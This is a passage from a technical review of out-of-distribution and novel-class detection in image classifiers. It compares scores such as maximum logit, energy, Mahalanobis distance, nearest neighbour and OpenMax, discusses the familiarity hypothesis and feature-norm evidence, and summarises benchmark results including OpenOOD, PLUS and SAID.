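Such flat outputs matter because real novel inputs seldom look exactly like image B. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that novel inputs often have a similar average logit to familiar ones, but a lower maximum and higher values for the other classes. For example, logits of (6, 4, 3) have the same average as those of image A but a top probability of only 0.84. This helps explain why the softmax score works at all. The paper proposes scoring inputs by the gap between the maximum logit and the average of the rest. This gap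 is 8.5 for both A and B, so the score, like softmax, is unaffected by a uniform drop.

One weakness of the maximum logit and the energy is that training does not directly fix their level. A classifier's usual training objective depends only on the softmax probabilities, so adding the same number to all of an image's logits shifts both scores but leaves the objective unchanged. Liu and colleagues argue that training nonetheless tends to lower the energy of familiar inputs. They also propose an extra round of training with outlier images, which penalises familiar images whose energy is above one limit and outliers whose energy is below another. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026) applied this method to photographs of plant diseases and derived the limits from its own network's energies instead of reusing the published values.

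### Distances between features

A high logit shows that an input has plenty of what the classifier looks for in one class. It doesn't show that the input resembles members of that class in other respects. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measure the resemblance with the Mahalanobis distance, a distance that takes account of how much each feature normally varies:

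1. For each class c, compute the mean feature list μ_c of its training images.
2. Compute a single covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the features vary, and vary together, around their class means.
3. For a new image with feature list z, compute (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c) for every class.
4. Take the smallest of these values and put a minus sign in front, so that familiar images score high.

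The Mahalanobis score can detect a new combination of known features that the maximum logit misses. Suppose one feature represents a T-tail and another represents engines under the wing. Aircraft of type 1 have a mean of (0.9, 0.1) on these features, and those of type 2 have a mean of (0.1, 0.9). Both features have a standard deviation of 0.1 and vary independently. A known aircraft at (0.8, 0.1) is one standard deviation from the type 1 mean, so its Mahalanobis score is −1. A new aircraft with both features, at (0.9, 0.9), is eight standard deviations from either mean, so its score is −64. But if each type's logit is ten times its own feature, the new aircraft has a maximum logit of 9, the same as an average member of type 1.

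This score depends on the pattern of activation, and it falls when activity is too high as well as when it is too low. An image at (1.3, 0.1) scores −16, and so does one at (0.5, 0.1). Because all the classes share one covariance matrix, an aircraft type that varies a lot in appearance is allowed no more deviation from its mean than a uniform one. Lee and colleagues can add a new type without retraining the network, by computing its mean from labelled examples and updating the covariance.

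The Mahalanobis score assumes that the features of each class form a single bell-shaped cloud. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested this assumption statistically and found that it did not hold for their network. Their own score makes no assumption about shape. Like the nearest-neighbour detector in the radar trials, it compares a new input with stored training examples, but it first rescales every feature vector to length one. The score is minus the distance to the k-th nearest stored vector. They used k = 50 for a classifier with ten classes and 50,000 training images. With k that large, one odd training image cannot make a novel input look familiar. They set the threshold using only familiar images, typically so that it accepts 95% of them.

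As with Shin and Kim's autoencoder, the rescaling hides a uniform weakening of the features. A known aircraft at (0.9, 0.8) and a new one at (0.45, 0.4) both become (0.75, 0.66). The method can detect missing activation only when it is uneven. For example, a new aircraft at (0.9, 0.1) becomes (0.99, 0.11), which is 0.61 away from the rescaled known one. Sun and colleagues report that the rescaling was essential and that distances between the unscaled features worked poorly.

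### OpenMax

OpenMax, the method of Bendale and Boult, gives the classifier an explicit "unknown" class. They call a network's list of logits its "activation vector", so their activations are scores for classes and not for features. The preparation takes place after ordinary training:

1. For each class, average the logits of the training images that the network classified correctly.
2. Measure how far each of those images lies from its class average.
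3. Fit a Weibull distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest distances. Bendale and Boult used the largest 20.

The fitted curve gives the probability that an image at a given distance is an outlier for the class. For a new image, OpenMax takes the classes with the highest logits (ten in the original experiments) and reduces each logit according to that probability, with smaller reductions for lower-ranked classes. The total amount removed becomes the logit of the unknown class. A softmax over all the classes, including the unknown one, then gives the final probabilities. The system rejects the image if the unknown class is the most probable or if the highest probability is too low.

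Suppose the class average is (10, 2, 1) and the new image has the logits (5, −3, −4) of image B. The ordinary softmax gives both the same probabilities, but they are 8.7 apart in Euclidean distance. If training images of this class rarely lie more than 4 from the average, the image is almost certainly an outlier. If OpenMax moves 90% of the top logit to the unknown class and leaves the other two logits unchanged, the top logit falls to 0.5 and the unknown class gets a logit of 4.5, which gives it a probability of 0.98.

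OpenMax mainly measures the pattern of evidence across classes. A photograph of a hammerhead shark normally also raises the logits for other sharks and for whales, but not for baseballs. Images constructed to get a high hammerhead score often lack these related responses, so OpenMax can reject them despite the high top logit. An unknown species of shark is harder to reject, because it may produce nearly the right pattern at a lower overall level. Bendale and Boult acknowledge that such close relatives can pass the distance test, so they also keep the threshold on the winning probability.

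"Towards Open Set Deep Networks" proves that OpenMax limits open space risk in logit space. The guarantee doesn't cover differences between inputs that don't affect the logits. The paper also recommends tuning OpenMax's several settings on a sample of images from unknown classes, a sample the nearest-neighbour method doesn't need.

The six scores respond differently when an image activates every feature half as strongly as a typical member of a known class does:

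| Score | What it mainly measures | Effect of halving every activation |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | Disagreement between classes | Falls, often only slightly |
| Maximum logit | Amount of activation, for one class | Halves |
| Negative energy | Amount of activation, over all classes | Falls |
| Mahalanobis | Pattern, including its strength | Usually falls |
| Nearest neighbour | Pattern only | Unchanged |
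| OpenMax | Pattern across classes, including its strength | Usually falls |

A detector can succeed even if novel inputs do not produce less activity. If nearest-neighbour distance separates new aircraft from known ones, their features must differ in pattern, but the new aircraft may activate just as many features just as strongly. A low maximum logit is more direct evidence of missing support for the known classes, although features that count against those classes can also lower it.

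## Evidence that detectors respond to missing familiar features

The maximum logit measures only how well an image fits one known class, yet it detects new classes about as well as several more elaborate scores. In 2022, Thomas Dietterich and Alex Guyer proposed an explanation they call the familiarity hypothesis. In their view, the score works mainly because novel images lack features that the network has learned to respond to, rather than because the network detects anything new in them. Premise 2 of the argument for deferring is that novel inputs do not strongly activate the learned features. Under the familiarity hypothesis, this weak activation also makes detection possible.

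### Presence and absence features

A class's logit can fall because evidence for the class is missing or because there is evidence against it. To separate these cases, Dietterich and Guyer classify features by how they respond to an object and by the sign of their weight. A presence feature is more active when the object is visible, and an absence feature is less active. A network can build an absence feature by subtracting a pattern's activation from a large constant.

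| Feature type | Weight for the class | Class's logit when the object disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Positive presence | Positive | Falls |
| Negative absence | Negative | Falls |
| Negative presence | Negative | Rises |
| Positive absence | Positive | Rises |

In the logit for a regional jet, a presence feature for T-tails might have a weight of 4, and an absence feature that is less active when a fuselage is visible might have a weight of −2. If a novel object lowers the first activation from 0.9 to 0.3 and raises the second from 0.1 to 0.6, the logit falls by 2.4 + 1.0 = 3.4. Both losses occur because something typical of the jet is missing. If the hypothesis is right, presence features with positive weights and absence features with negative weights should account for most of the drop in the maximum logit on novel images.

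The sign of a weight matters only relative to the weights that other classes give the same feature. Dietterich and Guyer started training from small weights and penalised large ones throughout. As a result, each feature's weights summed to almost zero across the classes, so a negative weight counted against its class.

### Fewer strong activations

The simplest evidence comes from counting the activations above a threshold. Dietterich and Guyer trained a network on six of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on all ten. On average, images from the known classes had about 10 activations above a threshold of 1, while images from the four novel classes had about 6. The novel images had fewer at every threshold except the very lowest.

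Other researchers had already found a related difference in the length, or norm, of the feature vector (the square root of the sum of its squared activations). Vaze and colleagues observed shorter vectors for novel classes on CIFAR-10, and *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* reports the same for photographs of birds. In *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition*, Van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues (2026) also found shorter vectors for novel classes in classifiers trained on parts of ImageNet, a much larger and more varied collection.

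Unknown images don't always have shorter vectors than known ones. *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) discusses PostMax, a successful detector whose designers observed that unknown images had longer vectors. The paper also points out that vector length varies between known classes, some of which have shorter vectors than the unknown images, and concludes that neither group has consistently longer vectors. A designer would have to check which group has longer vectors in a particular network before using length as a familiarity score.

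### Which features lower the maximum logit

When a novel object produces a shorter vector, the missing features could belong to the background rather than the object, for instance if the object appears in an unusual place. Dietterich and Guyer tested this with PASCAL VOC, a set of photographs that comes with outlines of the objects. They trained a classifier on eight kinds of object, including dogs, boats and trains, and used seven others, including cats, cars and sofas, as novel classes. Each photograph contained only one object. Because PASCAL VOC is small, they added 295,434 ImageNet images of corresponding classes to the training data.

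They then made a copy of each familiar test image with the object heavily blurred and the background left sharp. They counted a feature as a presence feature for a class if blurring lowered its average activation for that class by more than 0.02, and as an absence feature if blurring raised it by more than 0.02. The method can miss features that respond only to an object's outline, because blurring leaves the outline intact.

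For each novel image, they calculated each feature's contribution to the highest logit (its activation times its weight) and compared it with the feature's average contribution in familiar images of the same class. Image 838 had the lowest maximum logit of all the novel images. Its positive presence features lowered the logit by 6.232 compared with the average, about 83% of the combined drop. Negative absence features lowered it by 1.114, negative presence features by 0.130 and positive absence features by 0.050.

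The most extreme image might not be typical, but the same calculation for all 857 novel images gave a similar result. Positive presence features accounted for nearly all the variation in the score. In the novel images that the detector scored as most familiar, these features contributed more than in an average familiar image. Detection was accurate where these features were weak and poor where they were strong.

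One limitation is that the four types depend on how features change when a *familiar* object is blurred. A feature that responds to car wheels would hardly change when a dog is blurred, so it would count as neutral for the dog class. If a novel car activated that feature and so lowered the dog logit, the calculation would leave out this effect. Dietterich and Guyer report that their conclusions did not change when they lowered the cut-off from 0.02 to zero, which leaves almost no feature neutral.

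The result also concerns only the maximum logit, not the whole feature vector. Rabinowitz and colleagues argue that the logit discards useful signs of novelty. A class's weights are near zero for many features that matter only for other classes, so unusual activity in those features barely changes the class's logit. As an example, they compare 40 images of one ImageNet class with the unknown images that the network most confidently assigned to that class. The average logits were close, at 8.959 for the known images and 8.143 for the unknown ones. COSTARR also compares the features with the class average, both before and after weighting, and its average scores were further apart, at 0.647 and 0.369.

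### Comparison with the Mahalanobis score

Dietterich and Guyer derived three predictions from their hypothesis. The first was that the maximum logit would outperform the Mahalanobis score. The Mahalanobis score weights the features in the same way for every class, whereas the maximum logit relies on the features that the classifier has found relevant to each class. They compared the AUROC of the scores on five tests:

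| Test | Maximum logit | Maximum softmax | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 6 known and 4 novel classes | 0.883 | 0.878 | 0.597 |
| CIFAR-100, 10 known and 10 novel | 0.757 | 0.726 | 0.540 |
| ImageNette, 6 known and 4 novel | 0.814 | 0.784 | 0.454 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 known and 1,000 easy novel | 0.818 | 0.785 | 0.635 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 known and 1,000 hard novel | 0.732 | 0.718 | 0.515 |

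The maximum logit beat the Mahalanobis score by a wide margin every time, but it beat the softmax score only slightly. On CIFAR-10 the difference was 0.005, while results varied by about 0.03 between random choices of the known classes. The softmax score doesn't change when all the logits drop equally, so most of the useful difference between known and novel inputs must also have appeared in the gaps between the classes' logits. This is compatible with the hypothesis, because losing the top class's features also narrows the gap between its logit and the others.

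Later results on transformers, a newer type of network, reverse the main ranking. Shin and Kim tested novel images close to the ImageNet classes. With ResNet-50, a convolutional network like those Dietterich and Guyer used, they report an AUROC of 0.765 for the maximum logit and 0.554 for the Mahalanobis score. With the transformer ViT-B/16, they report 0.683 for the maximum logit and 0.790 for the Mahalanobis score.

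Even in ResNet-50, vector length explains much of the Mahalanobis score's poor result. When Shin and Kim rescaled every vector to length one before computing the score, its AUROC rose to 0.747. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) explains that the ordinary score tends to rate inputs with short vectors as familiar. When the researchers shrank the vectors of novel inputs to about half their length, the detector accepted all of them as familiar.

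Halving a vector moves it away from its class average in some directions, but it can still reduce the total distance by shrinking random variation in the others. Suppose a class average lies 20 standard deviations from zero in one direction and at zero in 1,000 others. A typical member has a squared distance of about 1,000 from the average, nearly all of it from random variation in those 1,000 directions. Halving its vector adds about 100 in the first direction but reduces the rest to about 250. The total falls to about 350, so the image looks more familiar than before.

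Dietterich and Guyer's prediction was correct for their networks, but class-by-class weighting may not be the main reason. Novel images have short vectors, which make the Mahalanobis score worse at detecting them and the maximum logit better. The comparison is therefore better evidence for weak activation than for their explanation.

### Training on extra classes

Another prediction was that training on additional classes would create more informative features and so improve detection. Dietterich and Guyer chose 10 known and 10 novel classes from the 100 in CIFAR-100, then trained one network on the known classes alone and another on those plus the remaining 80. For both networks, they used the maximum logit over the 10 known classes as the score. The additional classes raised the AUROC from 0.757 to 0.886.

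It also made many features more selective. In the first network, most features were active on 30% to 50% of the familiar test images, and all were active on at least 20%. In the second, 5 of the 384 features were active on at most 2% of these images, although 20 were active on at least 70%. Novel images still strongly activated fewer features than familiar ones did.

The improvement could also have an explanation other than better features. While learning the 80 extra classes, the network also learned not to assign their images to the 10 known classes. Since many CIFAR-100 classes are closely related, this could have lowered the known-class logits for novel images that resembled the extra classes. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from the effect of better features.

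Results with larger images suggest that the benefit of extra classes depends heavily on how a network uses them. Van den Bergh and colleagues compared a classifier that had one additional output for all the extra classes with two methods, Outlier Exposure and Objectosphere, that tend to shrink the feature vectors of extra images. All three helped on small photographs. On ImageNet, the additional output still helped, but the other two methods could perform worse than ordinary training when the extra classes resembled the known ones. Shrinking the vectors of the extra images also shrank those of similar known classes.

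Van den Bergh and colleagues reproduced the problem with handwritten digits by adding characters that look like 1 and 9. With the two shrinking methods, the classifier correctly labelled and accepted only 58% to 89% of the 1s, depending on the rest of the set-up, but more than 96% of the digits other than 1 and 9. An operator who tried to strengthen the novelty signal this way would create false alarms for particular familiar classes. They also warn that small tests with extra classes do not predict large-scale performance, and this warning applies to the CIFAR-100 experiment too.

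### The comparison with kittens

Dietterich and Guyer suggest that deep networks may detect only the kinds of variation that were present during training, and they compare this to an experiment on kittens. Blakemore and Cooper (1970), in *Development of the brain depends on the visual environment*, reared kittens in surroundings that contained only vertical or only horizontal stripes. When the experimenters shook a rod held vertically, a kitten used to vertical stripes ran to play with it, while one used to horizontal stripes ignored it. The reactions were reversed when the rod was held horizontally. The experimenters examined the visual cortex of two of the animals and found no cells that responded to the orientation perpendicular to the familiar stripes.

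The experiment is still well known for showing that experience shapes the brain, and Spillmann (2023), in *Colin Blakemore (1944–2022)*, writes that Blakemore is best remembered for this line of work. But the complete loss of responses was not a reliable finding. Stryker and Sherk (1975) re-examined it, and *Sparse Coding Can Predict Primary Visual Cortex Receptive Field Changes* describes the early recordings as conflicting, with some researchers finding no cells for the missing orientations and others finding no effect at all. Later studies found that the familiar orientation takes up more of the cortex than usual, by roughly 60% in one imaging experiment. Tanaka, Tani and colleagues (2009), in *A Postnatal Critical Period for Orientation Plasticity in the Cat Visual Cortex*, saw a marked increase in kittens that, at 16 to 30 days old, began wearing goggles that showed a single orientation.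 In kittens that started after 50 days, the familiar orientation took up less of the cortex than usual.

Cats also do not need visual experience to develop cells that prefer particular orientations. *Does experience provide a permissive or instructive influence* reports that cats and ferrets have such cells when their eyes first open, and that even ferrets reared in the dark develop them. Exposure to stripes therefore alters detectors that already exist, whereas a network builds its features through training. The analogy illustrates how limited experience can weaken responses to unfamiliar patterns, but it is not evidence about artificial networks.

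### Why novel inputs have shorter feature vectors

Two groups have tried to explain the counts and lengths described so far. *Understanding the Feature Norm for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Park, Chai and colleagues, 2023) shows that a layer's total activity can equal the maximum logit of a classifier hidden in the network. For any given input, the final logits are weighted sums of the activations in an earlier layer. The hidden classifier replaces each weight with its sign, +1 or −1.

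Suppose four units have the activations (3, 2, 0, 0), and the hidden weights for the correct class are (+1, +1, −1, −1). Both active units have positive weights, so the class's hidden logit is 3 + 2 = 5, the same as the total activity. An image with the activations (1, 0, 1, 0) has a total of 2 but a hidden logit of 1 − 1 = 0, because one of its active units has a negative weight. Park and colleagues prove that the two quantities become equal as the pattern of active units comes to match the signs of the correct class's weights. In a small network, the gap between them shrank during training on CIFAR-10.

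This explains why total activity can work like a confidence score, but the proof that novel inputs produce less total activity assumes that the hidden classifier gives them low confidence. Park and colleagues support this assumption with earlier theory, which has its own conditions.

They also trained networks on CIFAR-10 with different kinds of labels. When every image had the same label, total activity did not separate novel images from the training images. When the labels were random, it did, so training a network to tell images apart can make its training images stand out even if the labels are meaningless. But total activity separated novel images from new images of the familiar classes only when the training images that shared a label were related in content.

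Park and colleagues also found that familiar images leave *more* units at zero than novel ones do. Despite the apparent contradiction, this is compatible with Dietterich and Guyer's finding if a familiar image activates a few units strongly and a novel one activates many units weakly. For example, a familiar image might produce activations of (3, 2, 0, 0), with two above 1 and two at zero, while a novel one might produce (0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5), with none above 1 and none at zero. This may also be why Dietterich and Guyer's counts differed in the expected direction only above the lowest thresholds.

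Total activity can therefore be a poor score. In Park and colleagues' tests, its AUROC was 0.924 for a CIFAR-10 network but only 0.580 for an ImageNet network. Using the average strength of the active units instead of the total raised these figures to 0.949 and 0.923. On ImageNet, nearly all the useful information came from how many units were off. Missing activation was a good signal there only when measured as a lack of strong responses.

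Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. Training adapts each layer's weights to the directions in which activity from training images usually varies. Activity from an unusual image lies partly outside those directions, so the next layer passes on less of it, and the activity shrinks further in later layers. The output then depends increasingly on the network's constants, which tend to produce a cautious prediction close to the overall class frequencies. Kang and colleagues measured both the shrinking activity and its poorer overlap with the weights in networks trained on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10. They also found exceptions, including images deliberately altered to mislead the network.

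### Occlusion and other causes of weak activation

Kang and colleagues measured this shrinkage on familiar digits and objects that they had rotated or covered with noise, not on new classes. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) notes that vector length in face recognition similarly reflects the quality of the photograph. A short vector may therefore come from a poor image of something familiar.

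Dietterich and Guyer's remaining prediction was that hiding a familiar object's features should make it look novel to a detector that relies on missing features. They tested this with the blurred PASCAL images, treating blurring as an extreme form of occlusion. When images of both familiar and novel objects were sharp, the maximum logit had an AUROC of 0.671. When only the familiar objects were blurred, the AUROC fell to 0.540, so the detector could barely distinguish them from the novel ones.

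Blurring removes detail from the whole object, whereas a fence or a branch hides only parts of it and adds features of its own. *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion* (Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues, 2024) tested classifiers on images with real and artificial obstructions. When objects were seen through gaps in fences or leaves, classifiers could be much less accurate than people, especially if they were convolutional networks. The results confirm that ordinary obstructions can hide evidence a classifier needs, but they don't show how many false alarms such obstructions would cause, because the study measured accuracy and not novelty scores.

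Premise 2 is therefore true on average for the networks in these experiments, if it refers to strong activations rather than total activity. But as Dietterich and Guyer acknowledge, the detector measures a side effect of novelty, and occlusion can produce the same effect.

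## What the benchmarks show

An average difference in activation can still be too small, or too dependent on the network, to give a usable warning. Benchmarks for out-of-distribution detection test this by running many detectors on the same networks and the same novel images. The main ones take their familiar images from ImageNet-1K, the standard collection of about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes.

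### Construction of the benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues designed OpenOOD v1.5 to compare about 40 methods under the same conditions. They test on 45,000 of ImageNet's validation images and use the other 5,000 to choose settings. Their novel images come from five collections:

| Collection | Group | Content |
|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | Near-OOD | 49,000 images from 980 other ImageNet classes |
| NINCO | Near-OOD | 5,879 hand-checked images in 64 classes |
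| iNaturalist | Far-OOD | Plants from 110 species |
| Textures | Far-OOD | Patterns, such as stripes |
| OpenImage-O | Far-OOD | Varied photographs that human labellers judged novel |

ImageNet's classes are so diverse that Zhang and colleagues could not easily say which novel images resemble them. They instead sorted the collections into near and far groups by how well existing detectors performed, so lower scores on the near group are partly a result of how they formed it.

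SSB-hard comes from the Semantic Shift Benchmark, which Vaze and colleagues built using how closely classes are related in meaning. ImageNet's full database is a tree in which "elephant" lies below "mammal" and "mammal" below "animal". For each unused class, they added up its distances along the branches to all 1,000 familiar classes. The hard set has 1,000 classes with small totals, and the easy set has 1,000 with large totals. A novel class can therefore count as easy even if it is very close to one familiar class.

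These papers mostly give AUROC on a scale of 100. Vaze and colleagues, using the maximum logit as the score, report 78.7 on the easy ImageNet classes and 72.8 on the hard ones. For aircraft variants, the figures are 90.7 for the easy unknowns and 82.3 for the medium and hard ones together. Increasing the number of randomly chosen novel ImageNet classes from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered AUROC by only about 0.6. So the number of unknown classes, which is all the openness formula measures, matters much less than their similarity to the familiar classes.

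FPR95 is harder to compare because Zhang and colleagues count familiar images flagged as novel, while Karmacharya and colleagues count novel images accepted as familiar. However, Karmacharya and colleagues took their baseline detectors from OpenOOD's software. Shin and Kim also use that software and don't define FPR95 themselves. For one detector on SSB-hard, these two papers report 85.0% and 84.9%, which suggests that both used the same calculation, probably the one Zhang and colleagues describe.

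### Far and near novelty

In November 2026, Shin and Kim published results for 18 detectors on seven networks. The table gives the AUROC of seven detectors on a convolutional network (ResNet-50) and a transformer (ViT-B/16). RMDS is a version of the Mahalanobis score that subtracts an image's distance to the training data as a whole.

| Detector | ResNet-50, near | ResNet-50, far | ViT-B/16, near | ViT-B/16, far |
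|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 76.02 | 85.23 | 73.52 | 86.04 |
| Maximum logit | 76.46 | 89.58 | 68.30 | 83.54 |
| Energy | 75.89 | 89.47 | 62.41 | 78.98 |
| ASH | 78.17 | 95.74 | 53.21 | 51.56 |
| Nearest neighbour | 68.56 | 90.30 | 73.93 | 90.71 |
| Mahalanobis | 55.44 | 74.10 | 79.03 | 92.65 |
| RMDS | 76.71 | 86.17 | 79.99 | 92.61 |

Shin and Kim attribute the gap between near-OOD and far-OOD inputs to feature activation. In their view, only far-OOD inputs largely fail to activate the features of their predicted class. If they are right, the second premise of the argument for deferring holds for far-OOD inputs but not near-OOD ones.

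A recent result supports their view of far-OOD inputs, at least for convolutional networks. *Catalyst*, by Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, uses the last feature map, which records each feature's response at many positions in the image before the network averages them. It computes a statistic for each feature, such as its mean or maximum, caps it at a fixed limit, and multiplies the energy score by the sum of the capped values. When the statistic is the mean, this sum is the total activity with extreme values capped.

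On ResNet-50, this multiplier reduced the energy score's FPR95 from 57.48% to 28.42%. FPR95 is the share of novel images accepted when 95% of familiar ones are accepted. Adding ReAct, an older method that caps strong activations before the network computes its logits, reduced FPR95 further to 17.02%, with an AUROC of 96.18. These figures are averages over iNaturalist, Textures and two collections of scenes, so they aren't directly comparable with the table. On a near-OOD test of distinguishing CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, the method was only slightly better than the next-best one.

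### Dependence on architecture

ASH (activation shaping) sets weaker activations to zero, rescales the rest and computes the energy score from the result. On ResNet-50 it had the best far-OOD score of all 18 detectors, 95.74. On ViT-B/16 it scored 51.56, barely better than guessing, and its FPR95 was 96.77%, up from 19.52% on ResNet-50. On Swin-T, another transformer, it scored 44.64, so it tended to rate novel images as more familiar than familiar ones.

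A likely reason is that ResNet-50's final features can't be negative, whereas the two transformers' can, so removing the smallest values and rescaling the rest has a different effect. The Mahalanobis score instead rises from 74.10 on ResNet-50 to 92.65 on ViT-B/16. So the transformer's features do differ between familiar and far-OOD images, but ASH cannot detect the difference.

Handwritten digits are a clearer example because they look nothing like ImageNet's photographs. In Karmacharya and colleagues' tests, the energy score separated them well on ResNet-50, with an AUROC of 96.8. On ViT-B/16 its AUROC was only 52.7, and its FPR95 of 99.0% was worse than chance. The nearest-neighbour score reached an AUROC of 94.7 on the same model. In the transformer, digits produce an unusual pattern of features but about as much total evidence for the known classes as photographs do. Even a very unfamiliar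 input therefore does not necessarily reduce the activation that reaches the logits.

### PLUS: distance within a class's own features

Shin and Kim designed a signal called PLUS to improve near-OOD detection. It supplements an existing detector instead of replacing it. The preparation uses only familiar images:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the classifier's final features, rescaled to length one. Its dictionary has 6,144 entries, at most 32 of which are active for any image.
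2. For each class, average every entry's activation over the training images, and keep the 16 entries with the highest averages.
3. Take the decoder's directions for those 16 entries and convert them into 16 axes at right angles to one another.
4. Find the positions of up to 300 training images of the class along these axes, and record their mean μ and covariance Σ.

A new image then goes through three steps:

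1. The classifier predicts a class, and the software finds the image's position u along that class's 16 axes.
2. It computes z = (u − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (u − μ), the squared Mahalanobis distance from the class mean.
3. It puts z and the existing detector's score on a common scale, where familiar images average 0 with a standard deviation of 1 and novel ones should score higher. It then adds half of z to the detector's score.

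Suppose an unfamiliar jet scores an unremarkable 0.4 on the existing detector but 3 on z, because its tail and engines have unusual proportions for the predicted class. The combined score is 0.4 + 1.5 = 1.9, high enough to stand out from most familiar images.

The 16 entries are fixed for each class because individual images vary so much. On ViT-B/16, two images of the same class typically share only about 5 of their 32 active entries, so a missing dictionary entry is weak evidence that an image is novel.

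PLUS raised the near-OOD AUROC in all 126 combinations of detector and network. Detectors that had been failing gained the most, such as ASH on Swin-T, which rose from 46.47 to 70.79. Gains were smaller for strong detectors such as RMDS on ViT-B/16, where the AUROC rose from 79.99 to 81.47 and the FPR95 fell from 65.73% to 63.17%. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition of FPR95, a threshold that catches 95% of the near-OOD images would still flag about 63% of the familiar ones. Far-OOD AUROC fell slightly, from 92.61 to 92.36.

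To test which parts of the method matter, Shin and Kim added different versions of z to a Mahalanobis score with rescaled features. That score alone had a near-OOD AUROC of 79.87 on ViT-B/16. The full method raised this to 81.23, but using 16 random axes or 16 random dictionary entries gave no improvement. On ResNet-50, giving every class the same covariance removed nearly all the gain. These results indicate that the improvement comes from measuring how an image deviates along the directions that matter for its predicted class, relative to that class's normal variation.

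The sparse autoencoder is less essential. Using principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find each class's main directions worked slightly better on both transformers but worse on ResNet-50.

One result fits poorly with Shin and Kim's claim that far-OOD inputs lack the features of their predicted class. On the two transformers, z alone had an AUROC of about 89 on iNaturalist but only 74 to 78 on Textures. Shin and Kim explain the lower scores by saying that close-up patterns deviate little from the predicted class along its 16 axes. But if those images largely failed to activate the class's features, they should lie far from the class mean. The claim may therefore hold much better for iNaturalist's plants than for textures.

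### SAID: comparing features at several layers

Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Detection (SAID), which Karmacharya and colleagues introduced in July 2026, also uses features from earlier layers. They train one autoencoder for each chosen layer and compute the average list of dictionary activations for each class. For a new image, SAID measures the cosine similarity between the image's list and the predicted class's average at each layer. The familiarity score is the mean of these similarities.

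Like the nearest-neighbour score, cosine similarity ignores overall activation strength, so SAID can detect missing features only when other features remain active or replace them. Karmacharya and colleagues found that cosine similarity worked better than the other distance measures they compared.

Over eight novel collections, SAID averaged an AUROC of 92.4 on ViT-B/16, against 89.4 for the best of seven other detectors. On ResNet-50 the lead was only 89.6 to 89.3. The eight collections include digits, clothing and medical scans, and most of SAID's advantage comes from these and from Textures. On near-OOD images, SAID did about as well as RMDS on ViT-B/16. Both scored 72.6 on SSB-hard, and on NINCO SAID scored 87.3 and RMDS 87.2. On ResNet-50, SAID scored 64.3 on SSB-hard, well below the maximum logit's 72.5.

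Adding earlier layers to the final layer raised SAID's AUROC on every collection. The most useful layer varied, with NINCO easiest to separate at the final layer and Textures at an earlier one. So some evidence of novelty can weaken before the end of the network, where most detectors measure it. Using that evidence requires a separate autoencoder for each layer, which takes a lot of preparation.

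Karmacharya and colleagues also had a vision-language model judge whether the names of each image's most active dictionary features suited the image, using 200 familiar images and 200 images of new classes. The names suited familiar images more often, especially in later layers. So the novel images tended to activate the wrong features rather than none.

### Does better classification bring better detection?

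A detector's performance also depends on how the classifier was trained. Vaze and colleagues argued that the surest way to improve novelty detection is to train a more accurate classifier. On small benchmarks, they found a correlation of 0.95 between a classifier's accuracy on known classes and its AUROC for detecting novel ones. Across different kinds of network trained on ImageNet, the correlation was 0.88 for the hard novel classes and 0.63 for the easy ones. Within the ResNet family, it was at least 0.99 for both.

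They also applied the idea by training for longer, altering the training images in more varied ways and using the maximum logit as the score. These changes raised the AUROC on the small TinyImageNet benchmark from 57.7 to 83.0, which matched or beat more specialised methods. A vision transformer did not fit the trend, but its earlier training had included some of the supposedly unseen classes.

Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, reached a different conclusion by holding the architecture constant. They took 56 ResNet-50 models, all trained on ImageNet but with different training methods, and tested 21 detectors on eight novel collections. They report mainly AUROC. (For FPR95 they specify only a false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, which leaves the positive class open.)

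More accurate models tended to detect novelty better up to the standard model's accuracy of 76.19% (rank correlation 0.38). Above that level the correlation was −0.082, and over the whole range it was 0.04. Krumpl and colleagues describe this as a rise followed by a fall, but −0.082 is so weak that it is safer to say detection stopped improving on average. The rise also depends largely on a group of low-accuracy models trained to resist deliberately altered images.

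Averages hide large differences between training methods. Zhang and colleagues found that AugMix, which blends several altered copies of one image, raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.18% to 77.63% and ASH's near-OOD AUROC from 78.17 to 82.16. In their smaller test with 200 ImageNet classes, RegMixup, which blends different images, raised accuracy from 86.37% to 87.25% but lowered ASH's near-OOD AUROC from 82.38 to 79.38. Krumpl and colleagues observed that some strong regularisation compresses the features and narrows the range of the maximum logit, so the values for familiar and novel images overlap more.

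Some of the correlation with accuracy arises because familiar images that the classifier mislabels often get low confidence and so look novel. In Krumpl and colleagues' tests, the maximum softmax probability separated novel images from correctly classified familiar ones with an AUROC of 90.72, but from misclassified ones with only 67.70. If those values stayed fixed, raising accuracy from 70% to 80% would raise the overall AUROC from 83.8 to 86.1 just because fewer images would be misclassified. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same rise and levelling off appeared when Krumpl and colleagues tested correctly classified and misclassified images separately.

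The two studies are compatible if they measured different kinds of improvement. Vaze and colleagues compared networks that differed in size and design, and larger networks may learn better features as well as classify more accurately. Krumpl and colleagues held size and design fixed, so only training could raise accuracy. The pairing of model and detector explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, more than either the model or the detector alone. An operator who retrains a classifier to improve its accuracy therefore needs to test its novelty detector again. Krumpl and colleagues' main study covered only ResNet-50, but a smaller check on vision transformers gave similar results.

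### Familiar objects in the novel collections

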